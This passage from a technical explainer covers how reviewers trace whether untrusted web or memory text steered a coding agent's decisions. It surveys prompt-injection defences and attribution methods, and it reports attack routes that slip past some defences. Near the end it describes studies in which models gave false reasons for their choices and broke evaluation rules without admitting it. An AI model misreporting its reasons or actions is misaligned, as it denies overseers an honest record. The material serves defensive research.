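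The four models in the probe studies had 20 to 120 billion parameters, and larger ones may keep roles apart more reliably. Ye and colleagues also leave open the possibility that an enthusiastic product page containing no instructions could make the model itself more enthusiastic, and so more likely to recommend the product. This matters for the login run because the forum post is that kind of text. The saved note could be worse, since it is already in the agent's own style.

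The harness has to store the marks in its own memory, where nothing the model reads can change them. It can also show them to the model, but the reviewer's record shouldn't depend on whether the model uses them.

### The rule of inheritance

Taint tracking rests on one rule: anything derived from several inputs inherits the marks of them all. Write W(x) for the set of people who could have written x. If a step produces y from the inputs x₁ to xₙ, then

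W(y) = W(x₁) ∪ W(x₂) ∪ … ∪ W(xₙ),

where ∪ joins the sets together. When the step is a call to the model, the inputs are everything in the context, because the harness can't tell which parts the model used. When the step is a tool call, the result inherits the marks of the call, its arguments and any stored data the tool read.

Applied to the login run, with the agent reading its inputs in this order, the rule gives:

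| Step | Who could have shaped the result |
|---|---|
| Earlier run: the agent fetches the forum post | Anyone |
| Earlier run: the agent writes the note | Anyone |
| Present run: the agent reads the request and the policy | Developer, security lead |
| Present run: the agent opens the note | Anyone |
| Present run: the agent installs package K | Anyone |
| Present run: the agent sets a 24-hour limit | Anyone |

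The mark on package K shows the reviewer that a stranger's text could have reached the choice. It would show this even if the agent had opened only the note in the current run and never returned to the post. If the earlier run had dropped the note's mark, the choice would have appeared to the reviewer to rest on the team's own material.

### When everything carries the mark

The mark on the time limit is much less useful. The limit matches the policy, but it gets the same mark as the choice of K because the model set it while the note was in its context. The code, the tests and the agent's closing message also get that mark.

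Kravchenko and colleagues prove that this is unavoidable under the basic rule. The mark on a run combines its starting mark with the marks of everything the agent has read, regardless of how the agent used each text, and further reading can never improve it. Once the agent has read one forum post, the reviewer can learn from the marks only which actions came later, and the log's timestamps already show that.

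Over-marking also makes an agent less useful when the harness uses marks to block actions. Costa and colleagues tested an ordinary agent, with no attack under way, under rules that mostly forbade consequential actions once it had read untrusted text. The share of tasks it completed fell from 93.3% to 20.0% in a simulated Slack workspace, from 98.8% to 37.5% in banking, and from 75.0% to 37.0% in office work. The share barely fell for travel tasks, because the rules let many travel tools run even after the agent had read untrusted text. An operator whose agent loses most of its usefulness will probably relax the rules or switch them off.

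One way to reduce the number of marks, described by Costa and colleagues, is to estimate which messages influenced a response and then have the model generate the response again from those messages alone. The new response can carry fewer marks because the model didn't use the other messages to produce it. Wang, Li and Tian report that this approach agrees with full tracking in more than 85% of cases and marks considerably less. They class it as trading some certainty for usefulness, since it depends on the estimate of which messages mattered.

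### Letting a separate model read the page

Other designs keep untrusted text out of the agent's context. Most build on Simon Willison's 2023 proposal, in which one model plans and calls tools but never reads untrusted text, and a second, quarantined model reads that text but has no tools.

CaMeL, a system that several later papers use as a point of comparison, separates control flow (the sequence of steps) from data flow (the values that pass through them), according to Wang and colleagues. For example, an email might supply the date of a meeting without being able to add a step that forwards the inbox. CaMeL also checks permissions before each tool call. Wang, Li and Tian report that it achieves provable security on 77% of the tasks in its evaluation, which involved web and email agents. Coding may be harder to fit into this scheme, because a coding agent often has to read a file before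 it can choose its next step.

FIDES, the system that Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, hides text only when it would worsen the context's mark:

1. A tool returns text with a worse mark than the context has. The harness stores the text in a variable and shows the planning model only the variable's name.
2. The planning model can pass that name to another tool, and the harness fills in the text.
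3. If the planning model needs to know something about the text, it puts a question to a quarantined model and specifies the form of the answer, such as yes or no.
4. The harness stores the answer with both its untrusted mark and its form. A policy can then admit a yes or no into the planning model's context while still refusing free text.

A user might ask the agent to check recent emails and create a calendar event if one requests a meeting. The planning model needs only a yes or no to decide whether to continue. If the answer is yes, the quarantined model extracts the details into another variable, and the calendar tool receives them without the planning model reading the email.

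Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 user tasks and 36 attack tasks. With the rules on, no attack succeeded against either FIDES or the ordinary agent, so the advantage of FIDES was in completing more tasks. It completed 59.0% of office tasks, 52.5% of banking tasks and 47.6% of Slack tasks, well above the ordinary agent under the same rules. It did worse on travel tasks, completing 41.0% against the ordinary agent's 73.0%, because the model, GPT-4o, often handled the variables badly. A stronger model, o1, raised the travel figure to 68%, and current models would probably do better still. Few of the tasks needed fixed forms of answer, and the tests did not enforce them, so the results are better evidence for hiding text than for restricting answers.

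Untrusted text can still corrupt the quarantined model's output. If an email contains an instruction to write an empty summary, the user may get an empty summary. FIDES ensures only that the email's content did not determine who receives the summary.

*L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes a quarantined reader for an agent that sorts bug reports. A small program fetches the page and starts a fresh model with no project files, network access or other permissions. The program asks the model a fixed question, such as whether the page reports a fault in a particular component, and reduces the reply to "yes", "no" or "unclear". Any other reply, a failure or a timeout counts as "unclear". The program then discards the fresh model, and the main agent receives only the one-word answer.

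APPA does something similar without a permanent second model. It copies the agent's context into a temporary branch, which reads the page and returns a value from a fixed list, while the main context keeps its original mark. Kravchenko and colleagues observed no successful attacks in 1,320 protected test episodes, and the agents completed between 64.2% and 91% of their tasks. They warn that a hijacked branch can still return a false value from the list. A person has to decide whether to treat that value as trusted and state the decision in the policy.

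Any of these designs makes marks informative again. If a quarantined model had read both the post and the note in the login run, the time limit would no longer carry a stranger's mark. The stranger's contribution to the choice of K would be a single answer, recorded with the question and the permitted replies.

### How much one word can carry

Eisenach and colleagues calculate that the quarantined reader limits the page's influence over the agent to log₂ 3 bits (about 1.6) per answer.

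A bit is the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. One bit distinguishes two possibilities, two bits distinguish four, and n bits distinguish 2ⁿ, so distinguishing three takes log₂ 3 ≈ 1.585 bits. Whatever the page contains, the agent can end up in only three positions after the call, one for each word.

The figure is a maximum. If the three answers have probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃, the average information in an answer is

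H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + p₃ log₂ p₃).

An answer limited to "yes", "no" or "unclear" carries at most 1.585 bits on average, and only when all three are equally likely. If 90% of pages produce "unclear" and 5% each produce "yes" and "no", the average is about 0.57 bits. A 100-character free-text answer using only letters and spaces could carry up to 475 bits, enough for a command and an address.

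The limit applies to each call, so ten calls could together carry almost 16 bits, or 59,049 different combinations of answers. It holds only if the agent learns nothing from how long a call took or how it failed, and doesn't later open the page itself.

An answer of only a few bits can still settle an important choice. Suppose the login agent asks which of three packages a forum thread recommends. Someone who has planted a post in favour of K can decide the choice by controlling that one answer, which carries about 1.6 bits. Restricting the answer to three options prevents the post from passing the agent a command or a 30-day session limit, but it does not make the recommendation more reliable. Eisenach and colleagues acknowledge that a "no" can still be wrong.

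### Three routes from an input to an action

If the agent read the untrusted text directly, the reviewer has to work backwards from the finished run. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes NeuroTaint, a tool that examines the log afterwards. For each sensitive action, such as sending an email or running code, it looks for untrusted sources that reached the action and reports which of three routes they took.

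One way a source can influence an action is for its content to appear there, either copied or reworded. In one of the paper's examples, a web page contains a hidden instruction to include a confidential patient note in a research memo, using polished language and without quoting it. The memo repeats no sentence from the note, so a search for matching text finds nothing.

NeuroTaint compares the source with the action in four ways, starting with the one that needs the least computation. It looks for a unique code that it added to the source text when the tool returned that text, then for shared sequences of characters, then for similar overall meaning. Finally, it compares meaning passage by passage, because one planted paragraph has little effect on the overall meaning of a long page. The added code slightly changes the context that the agent reads, which is a drawback for a reviewer.

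A source can also influence an agent by changing only which action it takes. For example, a poisoned search result contains an instruction to send all findings to an outside server before running any code. The agent calls an upload tool when it would normally have run the code. It uploads its own research, so comparing the upload with the search result reveals little. NeuroTaint gives a second model two versions of the context, one with the search result replaced by neutral text, and asks whether the agent would still have made the call without the result. The answer is a prediction, which is weaker evidence than removing the text and running the step again.

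Content can also return through memory. For example, an agent stores a confidential financial forecast, and three days later, in a new session, it retrieves the forecast and puts the figures into a report. Neither session looks suspicious by itself. NeuroTaint saves the marks with the stored content, restores them when the agent retrieves it, and applies the same two checks to the report. *MemLineage* points out that these marks have no signature, so anyone who can write to the memory store can change them.

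The login run combines these routes. The agent reworded the post into the note, and the note came back through memory. This may have led to an installation that would not otherwise have happened.

### How well NeuroTaint finds them

To test NeuroTaint, Cai and colleagues built TaintBench, a set of 400 scenarios on 20 agent frameworks. In half of them, untrusted content reaches or changes a sensitive action. In the other half, the log may contain both an untrusted source and a sensitive action, but the two are unrelated. They compared NeuroTaint with FIDES, giving both tools the same lists of sources and sensitive actions.

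| Scenarios | Number | Flagged by NeuroTaint | Flagged by FIDES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content copied or reworded within a session | 130 | 122 | 86 |
| Content that changes only the action | 40 | 37 | 17 |
| Content that returns through memory or another agent | 30 | 28 | 5 |
| No flow from source to action | 200 | 16 | 106 |

The F1 score, the usual summary of such results, combines precision (P, the share of alarms that are correct) and recall (R, the share of real flows that the tool finds). It equals 2PR / (P + R), and a perfect tool scores 1. NeuroTaint had a precision of 0.921 and a recall of 0.935, for an F1 of 0.928. FIDES had an F1 of 0.522.

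The gap partly reflects the tools' different purposes. FIDES is designed to block dangerous flows while an agent is running, so it makes sense to treat any path from an untrusted source to a sensitive action as dangerous. On a benchmark that tests whether the content actually reached the action, the same approach produces false alarms. FIDES raised no alarms on four of the 20 frameworks, which accounts for 40 of its 92 misses. Those misses may have more to do with how the researchers connected it than with its method.

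Cai and colleagues also designed the benchmark around the three routes that NeuroTaint looks for and labelled the scenarios themselves, although they fixed the labels before comparing the tools. On two older benchmarks from other researchers, the tools performed almost identically. But those benchmarks label unsafe actions, so they don't show whether either tool identified the right source.

The main results come from runs with a small model, GPT-4.1 mini. When Claude Opus 4.6 ran the agents, NeuroTaint's F1 fell to 0.678, mostly because its recall dropped to 0.547. The stronger model probably ignored many of the planted texts, and the scoring counts a scenario as missed even if the flow never happened. Precision was nearly unchanged at 0.889, so the alarms were about as reliable as before.

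The false alarms are more worrying for the login case. NeuroTaint raised one in all 14 scenarios where an action merely shared a topic with an untrusted source. The command that installs K is likely to cause the same problem, because the documentation, the post and the note all mention K. A text comparison could link the command to each of them, whether or not any of them changed the agent's choice. NeuroTaint tests what would have happened without a source only when its text comparison finds nothing, so it might never run that test here.

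## Testing which inputs changed the decision

To find out whether the documentation, the forum post or the saved note changed the agent's choice of K, a reviewer has to remove them and have the model choose again. NeuroTaint only has a second model predict the result of that test. A reviewer with a complete log can run the test itself.

### Removing an input and rerunning the choice

The reviewer starts with the context the harness logged just before the agent chose K. They delete or rewrite one input, leave the rest as it was, and ask the same model for its next action under the same settings. The harness records the action without carrying it out. After many reruns with the original input and many with the change, the reviewer compares how often the agent picks K.

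*AgentSentry* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) runs such tests while the agent is still working. It saves a snapshot whenever a tool returns text, then replays the agent's next choice with a cleaned version of that text. The replayed tool calls never run, so the test can't send an email or install a package.

The reviewer usually has to keep the earlier steps fixed. If the whole task restarts without the post, the agent may search in a different order or group its tool calls differently. After ten steps, the two runs may differ for reasons unrelated to the post. *AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) therefore replays the agent's earlier actions word for word and changes only the text from outside sources.

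A fixed history can also hide influence. Suppose the agent opened K's documentation because the note recommended K. If the reviewer deletes the note but leaves the documentation, the model still has documentation only for K, so it will probably pick K again. The note would appear to have made little difference, although it may have determined the choice two steps earlier. To measure the note's influence on the whole run, the reviewer has to restart from the point before the agent opened it and accept more drift between runs.

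The agent's own reasoning can also preserve an input's influence after the input is removed. After reading the note, the agent may have written "K looks like the standard choice", and that sentence stays in the context when the note is deleted. Kim, Parmar and colleagues (2026) found signs of this in *CausalArmor*, when they tested a defence that removes planted instructions from tool results. Attacks succeeded 1.75% of the time when the defence left in place what the agent had written since reading the instructions, and 0.29% of the time when it blanked out that reasoning too. A removal test should therefore delete both the input and everything the agent derived from it, which the reviewer can find in the graph of the run.

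Deleting outside text can leave a context in which the agent asked for a page and received nothing, so it may search again. He et al. rewrite the text instead. Their system turns code-like structures into plain sentences and puts commands into the third person, so that "You should send the report" becomes "The text states that the report should be sent." A stricter setting also weakens claims that one step requires another. The rewritten text keeps its information but has less influence on what the model does.

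Rewriting the forum post in the third person would remove the command but keep the recommendation of K. If the agent still chose K, the reviewer would learn that it had not been obeying a command. To learn whether the recommendation mattered, the reviewer has to delete the recommendation or replace the post with one on the same subject that recommends nothing.

### When either of two inputs is enough

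Suppose the reviewer reruns the choice under four conditions, each time starting before the agent opens K's documentation, and gets these invented results:

| Inputs present | Probability of choosing K |
|---|---|
| Post and note | 0.90 |
| Note only | 0.88 |
| Post only | 0.87 |
| Neither | 0.20 |

The simplest method, leave-one-out, removes each input in turn from the full context. The drop is 0.90 − 0.88 = 0.02 for the post and 0.90 − 0.87 = 0.03 for the note. Both are far smaller than the drop of 0.70 from removing the two together because the decision is overdetermined, meaning that either input alone has nearly the same effect as both.

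In *TracLLM*, Wang, Zou and colleagues (2025) planted the same false instruction five times in long documents, then used several methods to pick out the passages most responsible for the model's wrong answer. Only 17% to 21% of the passages that leave-one-out picked contained the instruction.

The reverse method keeps one passage, drops all the others and checks whether the model still gives the same answer. On the same documents, 94% to 98% of its picks were right. It fails when an answer depends on two passages together. For example, the model needs both "Alice is taller than Bob" and "Bob is taller than Charlie" to conclude that Alice is taller than Charlie, so neither passage alone leads to that answer. The method has a different fault in the login run, where the post alone raises the probability of K by 0.67 and the note alone by 0.68. The sum is almost twice the effect of including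 both.

### Dividing the credit with Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. Here the players are the inputs, and each input's share is its average effect over every order in which the inputs could be added to the context.

With two inputs there are two orders. If the post comes first, it adds 0.87 − 0.20 = 0.67 and the note then adds 0.03. If the note comes first, it adds 0.88 − 0.20 = 0.68 and the post then adds 0.02. The averages are:

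post: (0.67 + 0.02) / 2 = 0.345

note: (0.68 + 0.03) / 2 = 0.355

They sum to 0.70, the joint effect. For a set N of n inputs, write v(S) for the probability of the decision when only the inputs in S are present. The Shapley value of input i is then

φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over every set S of inputs that leaves out i. The factor with the factorials is the share of orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i.

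Shapley values are easy to misread. Nothing the reviewer could remove from the login run would lower the probability of K by 0.345. That figure is a fair share of a joint effect, and it doesn't reveal whether the two inputs reinforced or duplicated each other. For that, the reviewer can calculate their interaction:

0.90 − 0.87 − 0.88 + 0.20 = −0.65

A negative number means that either input could replace the other, as a copy could. The number would be positive for two facts that the model had to combine.

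Because the note came from the post, the reviewer can instead treat the two as one group with an effect of 0.70. Grouping inputs by origin saves a lot of work, because computing exact Shapley values requires testing every combination of inputs. That means 32 conditions for five inputs, 256 for eight and more than a trillion for forty.

The joint test also helps estimate how likely it is that the recommendation changed the decision in the actual run. In 100 runs with the recommendation, about 90 choose K. Without it, only about 20 of the same 100 runs would, so at least 70 of those 90 runs (78%) chose K because of the recommendation. The reviewer can't be certain that the actual run was one of them.

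### How many reruns it takes

The four probabilities would in practice be estimates from a limited number of reruns. If the true probabilities in two conditions are p₁ and p₂ and the reviewer runs each condition n times, the standard error of the measured difference is

SE = √( [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / n ).

To distinguish a rate of 0.90 from 0.88 at two standard errors, the reviewer needs a standard error of 0.01 for the difference. The variances, p(1 − p), for the two rates sum to 0.09 + 0.1056 = 0.1956, so n = 0.1956 / 0.01² = 1,956, or about 2,000 reruns per condition. Even with that many, the measured difference would fall below two standard errors by chance about half the time. Detecting the difference four times out of five takes nearly 4,000 reruns per condition.

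The joint effect takes far fewer reruns to detect. With ten reruns per condition, the difference between 0.90 and 0.20 has a standard error of about 0.16, so the 0.70 difference is more than four standard errors. A sensible reviewer would first remove everything that came from the stranger, then test the post and the note separately only if the joint effect was large and their individual contributions mattered.

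Turning off the model's random choice of words doesn't make every run identical. He and colleagues did this and fixed the random seeds, but still saw occasional differences between runs, mainly because providers may send requests to different versions or machines. The setting also hides how close a choice was. If removing the post lowered the probability of K from 0.90 to 0.55, the model would still pick K every time because K would still be the most likely choice.

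If a model's weights are public, the reviewer can compute the probability of a particular reply directly instead of counting reruns. Providers of closed models typically don't offer this, so many researchers use a small open model as a stand-in. Kim and colleagues cite earlier work in which leave-one-out scores from models of very different sizes had a correlation of 0.94. But a choice like K depends heavily on which packages were in a model's training data, and the post might influence a stand-in that wasn't trained on K more than it influenced the agent. A stand-in is probably better for identifying inputs that may have affected the decision than for measuring how much each one did.

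### Searching a long context

The login run has five inputs, but a long run can have hundreds of passages, too many to test in every combination.

ContextCite, one of the methods that Wang, Zou and colleagues tested, deletes random sets of passages, records how likely the original output is after each deletion, and fits a linear formula that gives each passage one weight. By default it uses 64 random sets, regardless of the number of passages. A plain linear fit to the four login conditions gives the post and the note weights of 0.345 and 0.355, the same as their Shapley values. But the formula gives K a probability of 1.06 with both inputs and 0.36 with neither, because a sum of weights can't represent two texts that are each sufficient on their own.

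To find the passages responsible for an output, TracLLM divides the context into groups of passages, scores each group, keeps the highest-scoring ones, splits them in half and repeats until each group is a single passage. To make the responsible passages stand out, it averages only the largest fifth or so of each group's measured effects, and it takes the highest score from several scoring methods. The scores therefore no longer add up to the total effect, so a reviewer should read them as a ranking. Wang, Zou and colleagues prove that, with exact Shapley values, the search finds every responsible passage in two cases, when the output needs all of them and when any one of them is enough.

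*AttnTrace* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) mostly avoids reruns by using the model's attention weights, the numbers that determine how much the model draws on each earlier word fragment as it produces the next one. It scores a passage by the fragments in it that receive the most attention. When several passages push towards the same output, attention is split among them and each looks less important, so AttnTrace repeats the measurement on random subsets of the context and averages the results. The method requires access to the model's weights, or to an open model run on the same text as a substitute.

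The table gives the two papers' results for questions where researchers had planted five false texts in a database and the model read 50 texts from it. Precision is the share of a method's picks that were planted.

| Method | What it needs | Precision | Seconds per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | Probability of the output | 0.27 | 27 |
| One passage at a time | Probability of the output | 0.77 | 2 |
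| Shapley values, estimated from random orders | Probability of the output | 0.75 | 146 |
| ContextCite, with 500 random sets | Probability of the output | 0.74 | 170 |
| TracLLM | Probability of the output | 0.80 | 135 |
| AttnTrace | Attention weights | 0.95 | About 10 |

Keeping only one passage at a time does almost as well as TracLLM in a sixtieth of the time. The benchmark suits this method because each planted text could generally produce the false answer alone. The results in the table also come from attacks, so the researchers knew which texts caused the false answer because they had planted them. For a choice like K, which an honest manual and an honest post may both have shaped, there is no known right answer to check the method against.

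AttnTrace is fast, but a reviewer can't tell from attention which way a passage influenced the decision. Attention is a sign only that the model drew on the passage. The post's advice on 30-day sessions, for example, could receive a lot of attention in a run where the agent rejected it.

### Testing a tool call before it runs

Three defences against prompt injection, CausalArmor, AttriGuard and AgentSentry, use removal tests during the run, before the agent's proposed action takes effect.

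CausalArmor tests calls that could do harm, such as those that write files, send messages or run commands. For a proposed action Y and a text X in the context C, it calculates

Δ(X) = log P(Y | C) − log P(Y | C without X)

and divides the result by the length of Y. If a tool's output has a higher score than the user's request, CausalArmor cleans that output and has the agent choose again. A stand-in model calculates all the scores in one batch. In a test where the attacker could read the conversation and adapt, attacks on an agent running Gemini 3 Pro succeeded 88.9% of the time without a defence and 3.7% with CausalArmor. Tasks without an attack took 38% longer, and the agent completed 71.0% of them instead of 73.6%.

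CausalArmor removes one text at a time, so it would probably miss the forum post. With the invented figures, before the division by length, the post scores log(0.90/0.88) ≈ 0.02 and the note 0.03, although removing both would give 1.50. The developer's request would almost certainly score higher than either, since without it the agent has no reason to install anything. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could in theory spread influence so thinly that no single text stands out, and they suggest testing groups of texts in future. They argue that such attacks are hard to write because instructions tend to concentrate their influence. That may well be true of commands, but in the login run the agent itself spread a recommendation over two texts by taking notes.

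AttriGuard reruns each proposed tool call with the outside text rewritten. If the agent proposes the same call again, the call goes ahead. If the agent uses the same tool with different arguments, another model judges whether the original call still fits the user's task. In tests on four models, none of a fixed set of attacks succeeded. When attackers could adapt to the defence, they succeeded in 6.6% of 61 cases on Gemini 2.5 and 9.8% on Llama 3.3. The defence roughly tripled the running time, and on Llama it doubled the amount of text the model processed.

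All the successful attacks aimed to make the agent visit a particular website. The attacker only had to mention that the site had more information, without commanding the agent to go there. He and colleagues explain that an agent may reasonably visit such a site to help with the user's task, so the call passes the test.

A recommendation of K works in much the same way. Suppose the rerun produces a command to install a different package. The judging model then checks whether installing K fits the request to add login sessions, which it plainly does. AttriGuard would probably let the agent install K even if the post had caused it to choose that package.

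AgentSentry compares results across several neighbouring steps, so it can catch influence that builds up gradually. Zhang and colleagues observed no successful attacks in their main tests of it, and false alarms on 2.1% to 5.2% of harmless cases. All three systems are built to detect outside text taking over from the user, so outside text may still have influenced a call that passes one of these tests.

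### Different questions about one action

An agent's action usually contains several decisions, and each can come from a different input. If a reviewer of the login change asks only which input mattered most, the answer may correctly explain the session limit but not the package.

In *Auditing Agent Actions Through Query-Conditioned Attribution*, Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues (2026) make the reviewer's question part of the test. In one of their examples, an agent cancels a flight booking. The airline's rules and the customer's confirmation explain why the agent cancelled, while the booking number comes from the customer's original request.

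The A3Bench benchmark has 1,396 questions about recorded runs in simulated customer service and office work. For each question, it gives the step where the relevant information first took effect and the later steps that carried it to the action.

Their method takes the agent's action and creates an alternative that leaves out the part in question. For the login run, the alternative might be to continue without committing to K. A small open model then processes the history and both options. A program works backwards through that model to calculate how sensitive the model's preference between the two options is to each word fragment. The program gives extra weight to fragments related to the question and adds up the scores for each step. This takes two forward passes through the model and one backward pass, compared with about 41 forward passes for leave-one-out and 64 for ContextCite.

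The full system combines three small models. If they rank the same step first, it accepts that step, and otherwise a fourth model chooses among their leading candidates. On 1,041 questions kept back for testing, the system found the right source in 64.5% of cases, against 60.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, the strongest of the frontier models that Liu and colleagues compared it with. Newer models would probably do better. The averages also conceal large differences between types of question:

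| Question | Small-model system | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Which rule governed the action? | 85.9% | 54.3% |
| Where did this value come from? | 36.5% | 67.7% |
| Which earlier failure led to this? | 41.6% | 22.2% |
| What led to this unsafe action? | 94.8% | 98.8% |

Tracing the name K means finding where a value came from, and the small-model system does worst on this type of question. In 73.3% of its errors on such questions, it picked a later mention of the value. In one case, an agent found a customer's postcode in an old order and used it twice, and the system identified the first use as the source. In the login run, the same error would lead the reviewer to the saved note instead of the stranger's post it came from. The score rose to 51.5% when the fourth model decided every such question and had more candidates to choose from.

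At least one of two reviewers flagged 246 of the 1,396 questions (17.6%) because another source was also a plausible answer. The reviewers discussed these questions and settled on one source for each. The system still came first when Liu and colleagues left the flagged questions out.

Liu and colleagues say that their system traces the basis of an action in the visible history, not the causes inside the model. A model drafted the benchmark's answers and people checked them, so a high score means that the system agrees with a careful reader of the log. This helps a reviewer find where K came from, but the reviewer still has to rerun the choice to learn whether the agent would have chosen K without that input.

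### Changing only the stated source

A reviewer may also want to know whether the agent took account of who was speaking. To test this, the reviewer can keep the forum post's words and change only the label that names its source. Deleting the post would remove both the recommendation and its source, so the reviewer couldn't tell which one had affected the decision.

Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection*, tested which inputs changed an agent's decisions in 450 tasks. They wrote 250 of the tasks and adapted 200 from two existing benchmarks. In each task, the agent must choose its next tool call, and trusted evidence determines one right answer. The researchers examined the choice of tool and two of its arguments separately, which gave 1,350 choices.

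They added one statement to each context and marked it as coming from either a trusted current record or an untrusted outside source. The statement's wording and position stayed the same under both labels. Some statements supported the right choice, and others supported a competing one. For a customer who wants to exchange an item, a competing statement might be that the agent should cancel the order. The prompt included a policy on which kinds of source the model could rely on.

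The researchers first measured how strongly four models favoured the right answer, using the sum of the log-odds of its word fragments:

| Added statement | Marked as trusted | Marked as untrusted |
|---|---|---|
| Supports the right answer | +0.448 | −0.052 |
| Competes with it | −2.079 | −1.098 |

The models only partly followed the label. Marking a competing statement as untrusted roughly halved the damage it did, but should have prevented it entirely. If the right answer were a single word fragment, a drop of 1.098 would divide its odds by three, for example from 90% to 75%. Most answers are longer, so the effect on an action is harder to calculate.

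Liao and colleagues therefore also had five models produce the actions. Changing only a statement's label changed the action in 5.4% of cases with a competing statement and 1.7% with a supporting one. A changed action can correct a mistake as well as cause one. When the label on a competing statement went from trusted to untrusted, 4.0% of choices went from wrong to right and 1.2% from right to wrong. The models made errors in 6.7% of choices with no added statement, 9.5% with an untrusted competing statement and 12.2% with a trusted one.

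Without the written policy, an untrusted competitor led to errors in 14.9% of choices. The policy helped some models more than others, with one improving by 18 percentage points and another not improving at all.

A model's correct decision can also depend on evidence that happens to be in its context. In one task, a customer had authorised two bags, but an out-of-date preference in the context mentioned four. A small model correctly booked two. When the researchers removed the authorisation, the model followed the old preference and booked four. When they removed the old preference as well, it booked two again. In 2.4% of 12,120 comparisons, the model was right with the full context, wrong when one piece of valid evidence was removed, and right again when the competing unauthorised information was removed too.

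The session limit may be another such case. The agent set 24 hours with both the policy and the post in its context. To check whether it had really set aside the post's 30 days, the reviewer could delete the policy and rerun the choice, then delete the post and the note as well and rerun it again. If the agent chose 30 days in the first rerun and a shorter limit in the second, the policy had kept it from following the post's recommendation. An agent whose search missed the policy file would then probably set the limit to 30 days.

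These percentages come from a stress test. Liao and colleagues deliberately filled the contexts with conflicting material and used open-weight models with 4 to 70 billion parameters, so the figures don't show how often deployed agents go wrong. The sources were also only labels in the text, and a model might respond differently to a real search result or saved note.

The tests require someone to decide which sources may settle which choice, and people disagree about that. Three outside annotators with doctoral-level training followed a written guide to label 2,400 pairs of a choice and a piece of context. Their exact agreement was 67.1%. Their Fleiss' kappa was 0.61, which is only moderate agreement on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Their final consensus matched the researchers' labels 78.9% of the time. Two careful reviewers of the login run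 could likewise disagree, before rerunning anything, about whether K's own documentation may settle the choice of K.

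## What the agent says about its own reasons

Reruns take time and require a good log, while the agent can explain its choice of K in seconds. A busy reviewer may read that explanation and check nothing else.

An agent can give three accounts of a choice. Many models write out their reasoning as they work, before each tool call. At the end of the task, the agent sends the user a final message. Later, someone can ask why it chose K, and it will write an explanation. In the login run, the three accounts might include these invented sentences:

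- Working reasoning: "Options are K, package L or the framework's built-in sessions. K looks like the standard choice."
- Final message: "I added login sessions using K, a well-maintained package, with a 24-hour limit. All tests pass."
- Explanation on request: "I chose K for its strong security record."

The working reasoning's most useful addition to the log is its mention of L and the built-in sessions. The harness records the pages an agent opened and the commands it ran, so an option that the agent considered and dropped may appear only in its reasoning. A reviewer who knows about L can rerun the choice with L's documentation in the context. An agent asked to explain its choice afterward may also list alternatives, but it could be thinking of them for the first time.

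A final message is most useful as a set of claims to check. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) splits the sentence "you have 3 emails from Alice about the deadline" into three claims: the agent called the mail service, the service returned three emails, and they concern the deadline. Any of these can be false while the others are true. For the login message, the harness log can confirm the package, the limit and the test results. It may also show that the only source for "well-maintained" was the forum post, but it can't confirm that the agent chose K because of its maintenance.

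None of the three accounts proves influence. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper, argues that a model produces an explanation by the same process as its answer, without access to information about how it produced that answer. Asking for reasons can also change the decision. *Verify Before You Commit* (2026) warns that an agent's stated reason for using a tool may be a plausible justification after the fact, and that agents can store such reasoning in memory. The agent could write "K has a strong security record" in its next saved note, and would then read it as an established fact in a later run.

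### Planting a reason in the model's reasoning

To check whether a model reports its real reasons, researchers need to know at least one of them already. Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) ensured this in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* by writing the reason themselves.

Researchers asked three open models for lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. They chose 50 requests for which one item, such as Einstein, nearly always appeared in the answer. They then inserted a sentence into the model's reasoning with an instruction to leave that item out and a reason for doing so. The model continued from that sentence as though it had written it. Some reasons were plausible, for example that pseudo-scientific groups had co-opted Einstein's name. Others were extreme, such as a hatred of humans.

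For each request, each model produced 100 lists with no planted reason, 100 with a plausible one and 100 with an extreme one, for a total of 45,000 lists across all models and requests. The researchers then asked the models why the item was missing. A judging model counted a reply as disclosure only if it restated the planted reason as the tested model's own.

| Model | Planted reason | Lists that still included the item | Replies that disclosed the reason |
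|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Extreme | 26.4% | 5.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Plausible | 43.6% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | Extreme | 8.1% | 17.9% |
| Qwen3-235B | Plausible | 7.1% | 70.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | Extreme | 7.8% | 1.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | Plausible | 13.9% | 14.2% |

Without a planted reason, the item appeared in more than 99% of lists, so the planted sentences had a large effect and the written reasoning did help determine the answer. But when asked why they had left the item out, the models often gave a different, sensible reason, such as wanting a diversity of fields. "I chose K for its strong security record" is the same sort of reply, and a reviewer couldn't tell from its wording whether it was true.

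These rates are lower bounds because the definition of disclosure is strict. It is also unclear what they are percentages of. Hao and colleagues describe asking the question only when the item was missing, but elsewhere they describe asking it after all 30,000 lists with a planted reason. If they asked it after every list, some of the questions were about items that were still on the list. DeepSeek-R1's disclosure rate for plausible reasons could then be as high as 35.3 / 56.4 ≈ 63% of the lists that changed. The other rates would change much less.

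Hao and colleagues also argue that the models deliberately conceal the reason. Their evidence is that while Qwen3-8B wrote the false explanations, its internal activity partly matched a pattern associated with pleasing the user. This is weak evidence of deliberate concealment, because the strongest correlation was 0.56 and they ran the analysis only on the smallest of the three models. A reviewer doesn't need to know whether the omission was deliberate, because an explanation that leaves out the real reason is equally misleading either way.

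Stronger models have also given poor accounts of their own actions. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, gave five leading models cybersecurity tasks, with 475 runs each, and all five broke the rules in some runs. Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026) reports that less than half the time, when asked, the models both said what they had done and called it wrong. AISI does not think the models were trying to deceive anyone.

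### Why a web page is a different case

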